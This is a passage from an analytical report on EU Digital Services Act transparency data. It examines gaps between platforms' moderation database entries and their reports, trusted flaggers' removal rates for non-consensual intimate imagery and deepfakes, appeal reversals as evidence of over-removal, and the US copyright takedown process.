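In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out the cross-check that the Commission intended. They compared all 630.27 million statements that eight platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own standard reports for the same six months. The two sources should roughly agree, because each action in a report should have a corresponding statement in the database.

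The figures for X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube do not agree even roughly. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their house rules and actions they took after a user's notice under Article 16, the DSA's notice procedure.

| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | After users' notices: database | After users' notices: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
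| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |
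| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Some difference is normal because the researchers selected statements by filing date, whereas a report covers what a platform did in the period. Decisions from late December that a platform filed in January would be missing from the database count. This might account for gaps of a few per cent, as at Instagram. It could explain only part of TikTok's shortfall of about 90 million and almost none of YouTube's, whose report lists some 176 times as many own-initiative actions as the database.

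Snapchat's database records contain nearly 600 times as many notice-based actions as its report, probably because the two use different definitions of a notice. Trujillo and colleagues do not settle the cause, but Snap may file the millions of complaints it receives through its in-app menu as Article 16 notices in the database, while counting only formal legal notices in its report. If so, a complaint from a victim who taps "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" would count as a notice in the database but not in the report. Dividing removals from the database by notices from the report would therefore give a meaningless removal rate.

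Snap has also revised its figures. Its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) is a second version, released on 1 April, five weeks after the first. Snap kept the original online, so others can check what changed, but two people quoting "Snap's report for the second half of 2025" may be using different numbers.

The database also shows fewer actions on trusted flaggers' notices than the platforms' own reports do. YouTube's report lists 84 such actions, while the database lists one. X reported 922 and Pinterest 362, but neither filed a statement in the database that named a trusted flagger as the source. A victim-support organisation therefore could not use the database to check whether X or Pinterest had acted on its notices.

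#### The label "synthetic media"

X filed about 218,000 statements in the half-year and labelled almost all of them "synthetic media". The rest were a few dozen texts and a handful of audio items. It is not believable that X removes more AI-made content than any other platform in Europe and almost no ordinary posts, as these labels imply. X files statements only about illegal content that someone has reported, and such notices typically include insults, threats and hate speech that people typed themselves. Trujillo and colleagues count the label among X's critical inconsistencies. It may be a default value that nobody corrected.

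Some of the 218,000 may be real sexual deepfakes, but the label cannot help anyone find them. It also distorts statistics for the whole database, because filtering for synthetic media would return a large number of results, some and perhaps most of them mislabelled posts from X.

X's other gap is that it has filed no statements about breaches of its house rules since the database opened, although the DSA requires them. This gap matters more for victims of intimate-image abuse because X bans non-consensual nudity in its house rules, so the database leaves out the posts that X removes on that ground. X's standard report for late 2025 lists 20.87 million own-initiative actions under its terms in the EU, none of which are in the database.

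TikTok made the opposite error. It never used "synthetic media" in 169 million statements, and it is hard to believe that none of them concerned an AI-generated video. Trujillo and colleagues graded each of the eight platforms from 1 to 5, and only TikTok got full marks for completeness in the database. Their scale measures whether a platform filled in the required fields with enough detail for general analysis, so a platform can score well even if its records are useless for counting deepfakes.

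Other platforms often chose a content type that ruled out the label. Pinterest listed all its records as "other", nearly always with the description "Pin", which can be a picture or a video. LinkedIn also systematically chose "other". Meta did so in more than three quarters of its statements, and described all of those as accounts. If Facebook closes an account that posted twenty deepfakes, the database may receive only one statement, about the account.

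#### Late and missing statements

X also filed late, with a median delay of 30.9 days between a decision and the statement's arrival in the database, the longest of the eight. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, then spread the backlog over the following months. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October but caught up the following week.

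The 30.9 days are a delay in filing statements and do not show how long illegal posts stayed online, since a platform can remove an image in an hour and file a month later. The delay does make it harder to follow events as they happen. If a new nudify tool set off a wave of deepfakes on X, a researcher who checked the database after two weeks would probably see little, and could wrongly conclude that X had failed to act or that there was no problem. The DSA does not define "undue delay" in days, but other platforms of similar size took a day or less.

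### The legal ground

Even platforms that keep good records are likely to report few deepfake removals as removals of illegal content. Snap and TikTok told the Commission that they base all their own-initiative actions on their terms and conditions. When content breaks both the law and their rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest record it as a rule violation. X stated that it takes no action on its own initiative on the grounds that content is illegal. Facebook and Instagram were the main platforms that reported removing content on their own initiative because it was illegal.

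Platforms have an understandable reason for removing this imagery under their nudity rules. A moderator can apply a nudity rule in seconds, without knowing whether the person lives in Germany or Spain, or whether the conduct is a crime there. The result is the same for the person depicted, provided the platform removes the picture everywhere. But a government that wanted to know how often platforms had removed criminal sexual deepfakes would look first at the number under "illegal content", which would be far too low because it leaves out these removals.

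The database has an optional field for content that breaks both a platform's terms and the law. Snapchat was the only one of the eight platforms to use it systematically, for 28.9% of its records.

### Faults that the new template did not cure

Several of these problems date from the database's launch. According to Trujillo and colleagues, separate 2024 studies by Kaushal and colleagues and by Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms chose broad categories and cited their terms without naming the exact rule. In 2025 Trujillo, Cresci and Fagni published an analysis of 353 million records from the same eight platforms, covering the database's first hundred days. They found that platforms made little use of the optional fields, which include the deepfake keywords. Another study found the same weaknesses a year after the launch.

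*Trading nuance for scale* cites 2023 research in which X claimed in the database to moderate entirely by hand but acknowledged automated tools in its reports. In the latest data, X still marks nearly all its statements as manual. Meta's Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but have not classified any of their statements as fully automated. The 2024 and 2025 studies also found this discrepancy at Meta.

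The standard template let Trujillo and colleagues compare the reports with the database automatically, which earlier researchers had to do by hand. They gave X's standard reports 4.67 out of 5, the same as Meta's, but gave its database records 1.00, the lowest possible score. They suspect that separate teams at X handle the reports and the database. If so, X has much better data than it submits to the database, and the database is the wrong place to judge how the company treats victims.

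The researchers acknowledge that the scores involve judgement. For example, they gave completeness three times the weight of formatting because nobody can reconstruct missing information later. More importantly, the scores measure whether the figures are complete and agree with each other. A platform that rejected half of all valid notices about deepfakes would score well if it recorded this consistently in both places. The reports include accuracy figures for automated tools, but the companies produce these figures themselves and do not separate deepfakes from other content.

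Some published user numbers are implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Google blames the lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising the same person on several devices, but the figure counts signed-in users. User numbers matter here because comparing removals between a large platform and a small one requires dividing by them.

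### Checking form and checking truth

Enforcement has so far concentrated on matters other than the removal database and standard reports. KPMG, which compares the yearly audits of very large platforms, lists the transparency-reporting articles among the recurring difficulties. It also counts 58 formal requests for information from the Commission, mainly about how platforms assess systemic risks. These led to 15 investigations, of which three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 concerned its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The fine did not concern X's database records.

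Trujillo and colleagues propose making more fields mandatory, especially those on the grounds for a decision, and marking AI-generated content separately. They also want software to check every report before publication. For sexual deepfakes, a mandatory keyword would be the most useful change, because it would at least force moderators to choose one, though not necessarily the correct one. "Synthetic media" is an option in a field that is already mandatory, and X filled in that field 218,000 times with the same answer.

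Shultz describes a similar failure in advertising. The American Sunlight Project, where Shultz works, and the publication Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudify apps in which the legally required names of the payer and beneficiary were fictitious or impossible to verify. Checking for blank fields would not have caught this. Advertisers made these entries, not Meta, but Shultz's conclusion that outsiders cannot judge a platform only by the data it chooses to supply also applies to removal records.

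The database rejects entries that break its format, such as an answer of "maybe" where the form allows only fixed options. But it cannot check whether a record labelled "synthetic media" concerns a deepfake or an insult, because the records do not identify the content. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of records with the posts behind them. Under the DSA, researchers vetted by a national authority can request a platform's internal data, and a sample of a few hundred of X's records would probably show what the label means. However, Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have met substantial barriers when trying to use the DSA's access rules.

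## French trusted flaggers' removal rates

Trusted flaggers know which items they reported, so they can check whether each one is still online, which readers of the EU database cannot do. National regulators grant the status to organisations that have expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, work independently of platforms and send accurate notices. Each flagger must publish a yearly report that sorts its notices by recipient, type of content and outcome.

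Two French associations have published their first reports, both for 2025. Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* covers many kinds of illegal content that the public reported to the association. e-Enfance's *Rapport de transparence 2025* covers cases from 3018, the association's helpline for young people. Neither counts AI-made images separately. Point de Contact cited 18 legal grounds in its notices, including the non-consensual sharing of sexual content. None is specific to AI, so its figures for non-consensual sexual content combine real photographs with fakes.

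### How Point de Contact checks an item

Most people reach the association through a free web form. One of its four lawyers decides whether the item breaks a specific French or EU law. If it does, the lawyer traces the IP address to find which company hosts the item and in which country. The association informs the police and then sends the service a notice. When CSAM is on a foreign server, a partner hotline in that country contacts the host instead.

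Staff then check every day whether the item is still up, and send up to two reminders. Point de Contact counts an item as removed when people in France can no longer reach it, which would include an image that a platform blocked only in France or one that the uploader deleted. An item that stays up counts as online even if the service had a good legal reason to keep it. The association gives no removal times, so an image that disappeared after an hour counts the same as one that disappeared after six months.

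Point de Contact's lawyers processed 79,691 of the 122,317 reports received in 2025 and found 45,825 items illegal, a little over half of those they processed. This screening probably keeps many lawful pictures out of the notices, but the association publishes no error rate for it. *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), a summary by the international hotline network INHOPE, gives 45,086 illegal items instead, and Point de Contact's own percentage fits this lower number. The difference does not affect the removal rates, which are calculated from the notices.

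### One host behind the 97%

Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices, and 28,800 (97%) of the reported items are gone. The French hosting company OVHcloud received 26,543 (90%) of the notices, almost all about CSAM on one website where networks of abusers upload and exchange images. All but four of the items reported to OVHcloud are gone.

The other recipients received 3,097 notices and removed about 2,260 of the reported items, or 73%. The headline rate combines a removal rate of nearly 100% on 90% of the notices with a rate of 73% on the other 10%. Even if the other recipients had ignored every notice, Point de Contact's headline rate would still have been almost 90%.

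The OVHcloud removals matter to the children in those images, but they are weak evidence of what a woman can expect when she reports a deepfake elsewhere. The company confirmed only 16 of the removals. In the other cases, the association saw that the item was gone but did not learn who had removed it.

The annex lists the results for each recipient. Its entries for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) add up to 1,483 notices and 947 removals, a removal rate of 64%. INHOPE reports the same rate.

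| Recipient | All notices | Items gone | NCII notices | NCII items gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large online platforms | 571 | 58% | 47 | 94% |
| Other online platforms | 144 | 88% | 14 | 93% |
| OVHcloud | 26,543 | Nearly 100% | 90 | 96% |
| Other hosts and internet access providers | 2,382 | 75% | 1,332 | 60% |
| All recipients | 29,640 | 97% | 1,483 | 64% |

The largest platforms have the lowest overall removal rate but one of the highest for NCII, mostly because of X. It received 388 of the 571 notices, mainly about hate speech, and left about half of the items up, but it removed all ten NCII items. Without X, the largest platforms' overall rate would be 74%. The platforms' NCII rates are based on only 61 notices, so a few more refusals would have changed them noticeably.

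### Why hosts owe flaggers no priority

Article 22 of the DSA requires online platforms, which store users' posts and also spread them to the public, to deal with trusted flaggers' notices first. Hosts that only rent out server space must accept notices, and they risk losing their safe harbour if they ignore a clear one, but they may leave trusted flaggers' notices in the same queue as everyone else's. The law scales its duties to a service's role, and a host often has less control over a single picture. It may have to ask its customer to delete the image or else disconnect the whole site, including any lawful content.

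Point de Contact sent 1,422 of its 1,483 NCII notices (96%) to hosts and access providers, which have no duty to prioritize them. It wants lawmakers to extend this duty to hosts, access providers and search engines.

The association's own figures suggest that a duty to give its notices priority would help less than it hopes. French hosts and access providers took down 119 of 123 NCII items (97%) without any such duty. Those elsewhere in the EU took down 400 of 482 (83%), and those outside the EU 371 of 817 (45%). Five hosts account for 324 of the 536 NCII items that stayed online. One of them, Ava Host, left up all 70 of the items reported to it, and another, Cyberkittens, left up 96 of 99. In all 536 cases, the service did not answer the notice. A priority rule could speed up removal at hosts that work through a queue, but it would do little about hosts that don't respond to notices.

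Another reason for the poor results, according to a Point de Contact press release (2026), is that services often do not regard NCII as "manifestly" illegal, which lengthens the wait. This is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the annex, because the services that left NCII online gave no reasons.

### Who gave the flaggers a dedicated channel

Even where the duty applies, a flagger has to get the platform to recognise its notices. Point de Contact lists its dealings with 32 services, and only AliExpress, eBay, Pornhub and XVideos contacted it first. Nine offered a professional portal, including Facebook, Instagram, Discord and XVideos. X, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Pornhub had it use the ordinary notice form, and Telegram gave it an email address. YouTube confirmed access a day after Point de Contact got in touch, while Facebook and Instagram took five weeks and Snapchat six. At Pornhub,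 almost four months passed between first contact and access.

e-Enfance describes some of the same platforms differently. It says that TikTok gave it a dedicated portal and that Snapchat and Google have special forms for trusted flaggers. The two associations may have gained access at different times, or they may disagree about what counts as a dedicated channel. According to e-Enfance, the main advantage of a portal is that staff can follow each notice and appeal from one place. A portal did not obviously lead to more removals for Point de Contact: Instagram, which provided one, removed 45 of 54 items, and TikTok, which did not, removed 48 of 58.

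### Young victims and the 3018 helpline

In 2025, e-Enfance passed on 4,150 requests to remove accounts or content. The victims were minors in 3,326 cases and aged 18 to 25 in the other 824. Only 1,946 of the requests went to online platforms under the DSA's priority rule, while five went to hosts and 2,199 concerned private messages, which the DSA does not cover.

| Platform | e-Enfance notices | Removed | Average time to reply | Appeals e-Enfance won | Removed after Point de Contact's notices |
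|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 83% | 2.2 days | 19 of 28 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 56% | 1.6 days | 13 of 26 | 83% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 43% | 1.1 days | 13 of 23 | 2 of 7 |
| Facebook | 66 | 30% | 3.9 days | 7 of 13 | 70% |
| X | 65 | 23% | 1 day | 0 of 6 | 51% |
| YouTube | 52 | 35% | 2.9 days | 1 of 8 | 2 of 10 |

In the same year, Facebook removed 70% of what one French flagger reported and 30% of what the other reported, most likely because the two reported different kinds of content. e-Enfance's cases include non-sexual photos posted without permission, bullying, and accounts of children under 13, and Facebook rejected many of these because it found no violation. A removal rate therefore depends on what the flagger reports as well as on the platform's diligence.

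The times measure how long a platform took to reply, including when it refused to remove the content. X was the fastest of the six but removed the smallest share. Roblox, a gaming platform, replied on the same day and removed none of the seven items that e-Enfance reported.

On Snapchat, e-Enfance waited an average of 1.1 days for a decision, while Snap reports a median of one minute for sexual content. The e-Enfance figure includes refusals, which Snap's excludes, and because it is a mean, a few slow cases can raise it. It also covers cases serious enough that a young person contacted a helpline, so it is the better guide for a victim whose case needs explaining.

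The 43% for Snapchat may be too low. According to e-Enfance, Snapchat sometimes replies that it has taken appropriate action without saying what it did, and the association's tables list these "confidential measures" separately from removals. Removal rates were higher for sexual images shared without consent. Snapchat removed 35 of 50 and TikTok 23 of 25. These cases involve victims up to the age of 25, so they include both CSAM and NCII.

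e-Enfance also appealed when it thought a refusal was wrong. On the six platforms in the table it won 53 of 104 appeals. It chose which refusals to contest, so this does not mean that half of all refusals were mistakes. But a teenager who reports alone and gets the same first answer may well give up there.

Helpline staff handle cases in which someone has used an AI "undressing" tool on a young person's picture. e-Enfance's tables have no separate line for these cases, so they may appear under non-consensual sharing, sextortion or bullying. In November 2025, a 16-year-old told the 3018 helpline that members of a Telegram channel with more than 500 subscribers were sharing pornographic montages made from her photos. Some of the material had also reached Leakimedia, a site for leaked intimate images. When staff tried to report it there, the contact form rejected their message as spam. e-Enfance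 does not say whether the montages were made with AI.

### What the flaggers can afford to do

The number of notices also depends on how many people a flagger can pay to write them. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven trusted flaggers in late 2025 and discussed the results with some of them in a workshop. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Several described the work as an extra task with no budget or dedicated staff. Meta accepted 20 links at a time. Another platform accepted ten, and flaggers had to submit them through an access link that expired after an hour.

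These limits also make speed harder to measure. Flaggers at the workshop debated whether to measure from when they send a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. Some confirmations never arrive, which leaves only the flagger's own record. One interviewee found fewer than ten of their organisation's notices in the EU database after sending dozens. Trujillo and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the platforms' own counts.

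The seven organisations worked in different fields and made up about 15% of the flaggers accredited at the time. They volunteered, so those with the most complaints may have been more eager to take part. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators. One flagger that deals with consumer goods and intellectual property reported a very high success rate and attributed this to how clear-cut infringements are, which again suggests that the subject matters as much as the platform.

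Point de Contact and the 3018 helpline do not have enough staff to handle everything reported to them. Reports to Point de Contact rose by 186% in a year, and its four lawyers left more than a third of them unprocessed. The 3018 helpline could respond to 36% of the contacts it received, and a full case takes a member of staff 60 to 75 minutes. Both associations pursue the most serious cases further than the rest, so their notices are not a random sample of what people report.

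Point de Contact's funding also raises a question about its independence. Its platform members, including Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, paid 12% of its 2025 budget. None sat on its board, and the association has since barred them from it. X was also a member but decided to leave in 2026. e-Enfance has no platform members.

Both associations want a European fund for trusted flaggers. Point de Contact would finance it from DSA fines, and e-Enfance from a charge on the largest platforms and search engines. e-Enfance proposes distributing the money partly by the number of notices sent under the priority rule. That criterion would exclude 1,422 of Point de Contact's 1,483 NCII notices because they went to hosts and access providers. Those services account for nearly all of the images that stayed online.

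## Appeals and reversals as evidence of over-removal

Trusted flaggers record abusive images that platforms leave online, but no comparable organisation records lawful images removed by mistake. The main evidence of over-removal in the EU therefore comes from users who challenged a decision and won.

### Internal complaints and out-of-court bodies

Under the DSA, users can challenge a platform's decision in two ways, by complaining to the platform or by taking the dispute to a certified independent body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight member states. Eder, Russo and colleagues work for User Rights in Berlin, which is one of the nine, and for Tremau, which sells moderation software. Platforms pay for the dispute procedure, which should normally take no more than 90 days. Each body chooses the languages and kinds of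 content it handles.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

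*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post by Maynard on a personal website, adds up the standard reports of the largest services for the second half of 2025. These services reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. This rate does not measure the share of removals that platforms get wrong. It covers everything they moderate, including goods for sale, and counts a restored shoe listing the same as a restored nude photograph. The rate was 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN and 90.3% at Google Shopping, but 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube.

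A reversal can also lead to a removal. If the network had refused the colleague's notice and then accepted it after she complained, that would have been a reversal.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

By Maynard's count, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million. In the same half-year it reported taking 258.69 million actions on its own initiative, or about a hundred for every six complaints. If TikTok had been wrong equally often in the cases nobody contested, it would have made about 120 million mistakes in six months.

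There is little reason to assume that appealed removals are typical of all removals. People who knowingly posted pornography on a service that bans it have less reason to appeal than people whose holiday photo was removed. But many users with a good case never appeal. Some miss the notification or don't think the post is worth the trouble, and some may not want another stranger to look at an intimate picture. Nobody knows how these effects balance out.

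Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, instead propose treating the number of reversals as a minimum for the number of mistaken removals. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical and uses no platform data. They argue that each reversal concedes a mistake, so a platform must have made at least as many mistakes as it reversed. If few people complain, the minimum falls further below the true number but is still a minimum. This holds only if the second reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same standard, and if every reversal belongs to the set of removals being examined. In their example, a platform that has promised an error rate of at most 3% removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

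TikTok's 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of its own-initiative actions, yet it reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated tools, which would mean that only 2.4% of their removals were wrong. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because some of the reversals may concern decisions made before July or reports that TikTok had wrongly rejected, and the 97.6% covers only automated removals. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a mismatch of this kind is the most likely explanation when such figures seem to contradict each other. TikTok could show whether they do by publishing both figures for the same set of decisions.

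Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, compared with the 52% the Commission reported for the first half. Much of the rise probably reflects a change of procedure. According to its first transparency report, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, began in August 2025 to rule for the user whenever a platform failed to send the disputed content. Its second *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that these "default decisions" made up 7,378 of more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where staff saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

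User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. In cases where platforms should have sent it the content they had restricted, it made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, nearly always in the user's favor. These default decisions are evidence that the platform did not cooperate, but they do not show whether the removal was right.

### What platforms report about their automated tools

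Since 2025, the standard reports have had to include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the eight largest social networks. The last column of the table shows each platform's error rate multiplied by the number of own-initiative actions it reported for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Wrong actions implied in six months |
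|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.96 | 0.52 | 6.9 million |
| Instagram | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.98 | 0.87 | 80,000 |
| Pinterest | 0.96 | 0.93 | 7.4 million |
| Snapchat | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.2 million |
| TikTok | 0.976 | 0.938 | 6.2 million |
| X | 0.998 | 0.987 | 42,000 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 4.1 million |

Facebook's precision of 0.96 means that 4% of its actions were wrong. For its 171.81 million actions in the EU, that is 6.87 million mistakes, or about 37,000 a day. This estimate assumes that the precision of the automated tools also applies to decisions in which people took part, and that Facebook measured it on a representative sample. The total also includes actions other than removals, such as closing accounts, and covers every subject, so the number of mistakes concerning nudity can't be calculated from it. Meta's worldwide precision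 for Facebook, about 91%, would imply about 15 million mistakes, but it covers a different territory and perhaps a different mix of decisions.

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000 for tools that missed about half of the violating content. Accuracy includes every decision to leave an ordinary post alone, so a tool that removed nothing would score almost as well.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that its tools caught three in every 2,000 violating items, but it reported 0.9996 for advertisements. YouTube may have counted something different from the other platforms. The standard template requires platforms to explain how they calculated the indicators but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, lets them choose the method. A platform could report the share of its decisions that were not overturned after a user complained, and its reported accuracy would then improve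 whenever it granted fewer complaints.

Reversal rates also rank the platforms' precision wrongly. YouTube reports the lowest precision of the eight and reversed only 9.6% of complaints, while TikTok reports much higher precision and reversed almost half. YouTube also suspended 1.5 million users for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, by far the most of any service Maynard covers. YouTube's low reversal rate could come from many hopeless complaints or from strict review, and the published numbers fit either explanation.

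Facebook's high precision and low recall are what one would expect if the company would rather miss violations than remove lawful posts. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a reduction in mistakes to more targeted use of automation. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people affected by digital violence, found that Facebook and Instagram removed a significantly smaller share of illegal content in early 2025. The timing is consistent with Meta's steps having reduced removals, but HateAid's finding covers illegal content in general, and other changes may have contributed.

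### Wrongly removed sexual content

Appeals Centre Europe breaks down its decisions by subject, which neither the Commission nor Maynard does for reversals. In the year to March 2026, it overturned 111 of the 229 removals (48%) it reviewed under platforms' rules on adult nudity and sexual activity. It also reviewed 18 decisions to leave such content up and overturned 11.

Some removals were clear mistakes. Facebook removed a picture by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, although both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta also removed a Polish user's image of a man examining himself for testicular cancer, which its exception for self-examination should have allowed. The Oversight Board (2024) describes two educational posts about ovulation that Meta removed under its nudity rule and restored only after the Board raised the cases.

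The 48% covers only cases that people took to an outside body, so it cannot be extended to all nudity removals. Appeals Centre Europe's first report put the share of nudity decisions it overturned at 57%. The drop is weak evidence that platforms have improved, because the two reporting periods overlap by five months and the earlier figure combines removals with content left up.

These cases also provide little evidence about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because Appeals Centre Europe does not handle impersonation, CSAM or disputes about illegal content. This excludes many of the complaints that a deepfake victim might bring.

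#### Adults who post their own images

A body like Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If a woman posts a nude picture of herself on Facebook and none of the exceptions in Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy applies, removing it is correct by that standard, even though the picture is lawful. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. The EU data therefore measure how often platforms misapply their rules, which already prohibit most lawful sexual expression, but not how much of that expression they remove.

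Losing an account is worse than losing one post for people who earn money from their pictures. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and nudity was the second most common ground for suspension. Platforms sent the content in fewer than 150 of these cases. When they did, the centre overturned about a third of the suspensions, so some creators have a good case, but hardly any get a review of what they posted.

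#### News and testimony about sexual violence

The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* concerns two videos that women filmed on buses. In one, which a large Indian news organisation posted on Facebook, a man tries to grope the woman filming and she confronts him. In the other, which a Brazilian user who identifies as a journalist posted on Instagram, a man holds his clothed genitals. Meta removed both under its adult sexual exploitation policy, which also bans NCII. Both users appealed, and human reviewers rejected the appeals. Meta restored the videos after the Board chose the cases.

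In Meta's records, each failed appeal would have counted as confirmation that the removal was right. The Brazilian case shows how a wrong removal can survive appeal. Meta's public policy recognises that survivors need to share their experiences, but its internal guidance instructed reviewers to remove any footage of public masturbation that identified the man, even if the post condemned him. A second reviewer following the same guidance would make the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, which lowers a platform's reversals and makes its precision look higher. Moderation of sexual content is especially prone to this problem because it depends so much on exceptions for context.

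#### False notices

Meta fears that people will falsely report images that consenting adults have shared, and critics of the US 48-hour rule predict the same. It is hard to judge from the EU figures how common this is. Under the DSA, platforms can suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded notices, and Maynard counts 438 such suspensions in six months on the largest services, across all kinds of content. Either few people repeatedly file such notices or platforms seldom look for them. In the Brazilian case, one user reported the video for prostitution and another for nudity. Both labels were wrong, but the reviewers removed the video on a third ground, so the mistake was Meta's.

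### Which error is worse

Victims' advocates argue that a wrong removal is a minor harm worth accepting. A platform can restore a lawful picture, but it cannot recall the copies of a deepfake that others have saved. The Oversight Board adds that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image, so labelling it as fake would not be enough. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, told the Board about women in Italy and Britain who suffered this abuse and later became victims of honour killings. The Board accepts that presuming AI-made sexual images to be non-consensual would sometimes remove pictures that adults made willingly, but considers this justified by the severity of the harm. Meta already applies a similar principle to real photographs, removing sexual imagery by default to keep non-consensual and underage material off its services.

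If leaving up an abusive image does 20 times as much harm as removing a lawful one, a platform that wants to do the least harm should remove any image with more than a one in 21 chance of being abusive, because the expected harms are equal at one in 21. It would then remove images that were 95% likely to be lawful. People who think 20 is far too low for a sexual deepfake would remove even more.

Free-speech advocates can accept the arithmetic and still dispute its inputs. A wrong removal often does more harm than the loss of one picture. The Indian news organisation also received a strike and a temporary limit on its account, and when Meta restored the two bus videos, it added a warning screen that kept them out of recommendations to other users. Those harmed include survivors of sexual violence who post about it. The odds would also change if every report led to a removal, because people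 who wanted to silence someone would send more false reports, and a report would become weaker evidence of abuse.

Much therefore depends on how quickly platforms correct their mistakes, and corrections have been slow. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a case. The Czech photographer complained in December 2025 and got the picture back in March 2026. Platforms also differ in how often they follow non-binding out-of-court decisions. User Rights found that the outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Most lawful images that Meta wrongly removes may therefore stay down even if the user wins the dispute.

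Victims do no better when they appeal. HateAid reports that platforms often give them no reference number, and that some have no internal complaint procedure. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists 161 appeals against decisions on reports in the first half of 2025. Automattic declared 159 invalid, rejected two and approved none.

The case for removing first is strongest when the person in the picture reports it. Her report is good evidence that she did not consent, and a mistaken removal does the uploader little harm if a moderator checks it within hours. The case is much weaker for software that removes nudity in bulk, because most of what it catches was probably lawful and no victim has asked for help. The case for the Board's proposal to treat signs of AI impersonation as evidence that the person did not consent falls between the two. If the uploader had disclosed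 the use of AI and nothing in the post pointed to a real person, Meta could conclude that the picture showed no real person and leave it up.

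## The test of X's copyright and nudity reports

Under US copyright law, platforms already remove images based on one person's complaint, before anyone has decided whether the complaint is valid. In 2024, a team based mainly at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of nonexistent women on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. Within three weeks, X had removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement and none of the 25 reported for nudity.

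### How a copyright notice works

To keep the copyright safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a platform must name an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and act "expeditiously" once it learns of an infringing copy. A platform that fails these conditions can't rely on Section 230 instead, because it excludes intellectual property.

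Only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, may send a notice. The owner of a photograph is normally the person who took it. The sender must sign the notice, identify the original work, say where the copy is, give contact details and declare a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The penalty of perjury applies only to the statement that the sender may act for the owner, but a sender who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages to anyone harmed by it. If a notice identifies the work, the copy and the sender but is otherwise incomplete, the platform must try to get the rest from the sender.

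The platform then removes the material and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. The uploader must swear that they believe the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept that a US federal court may hear the dispute. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the person who complained. Unless that person sues, the platform must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. The law that now requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has no counter-notice process, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

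A platform that ignores a valid notice loses its protection for that item. The owner can then sue, but must still prove that the platform is liable under ordinary copyright law. Damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. A platform that removes the item in good faith and follows the procedure is not liable to the uploader, even if the complaint was unfounded. Platforms therefore risk much less by complying with a notice than by ignoring it.

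### Fifty pictures and ten accounts

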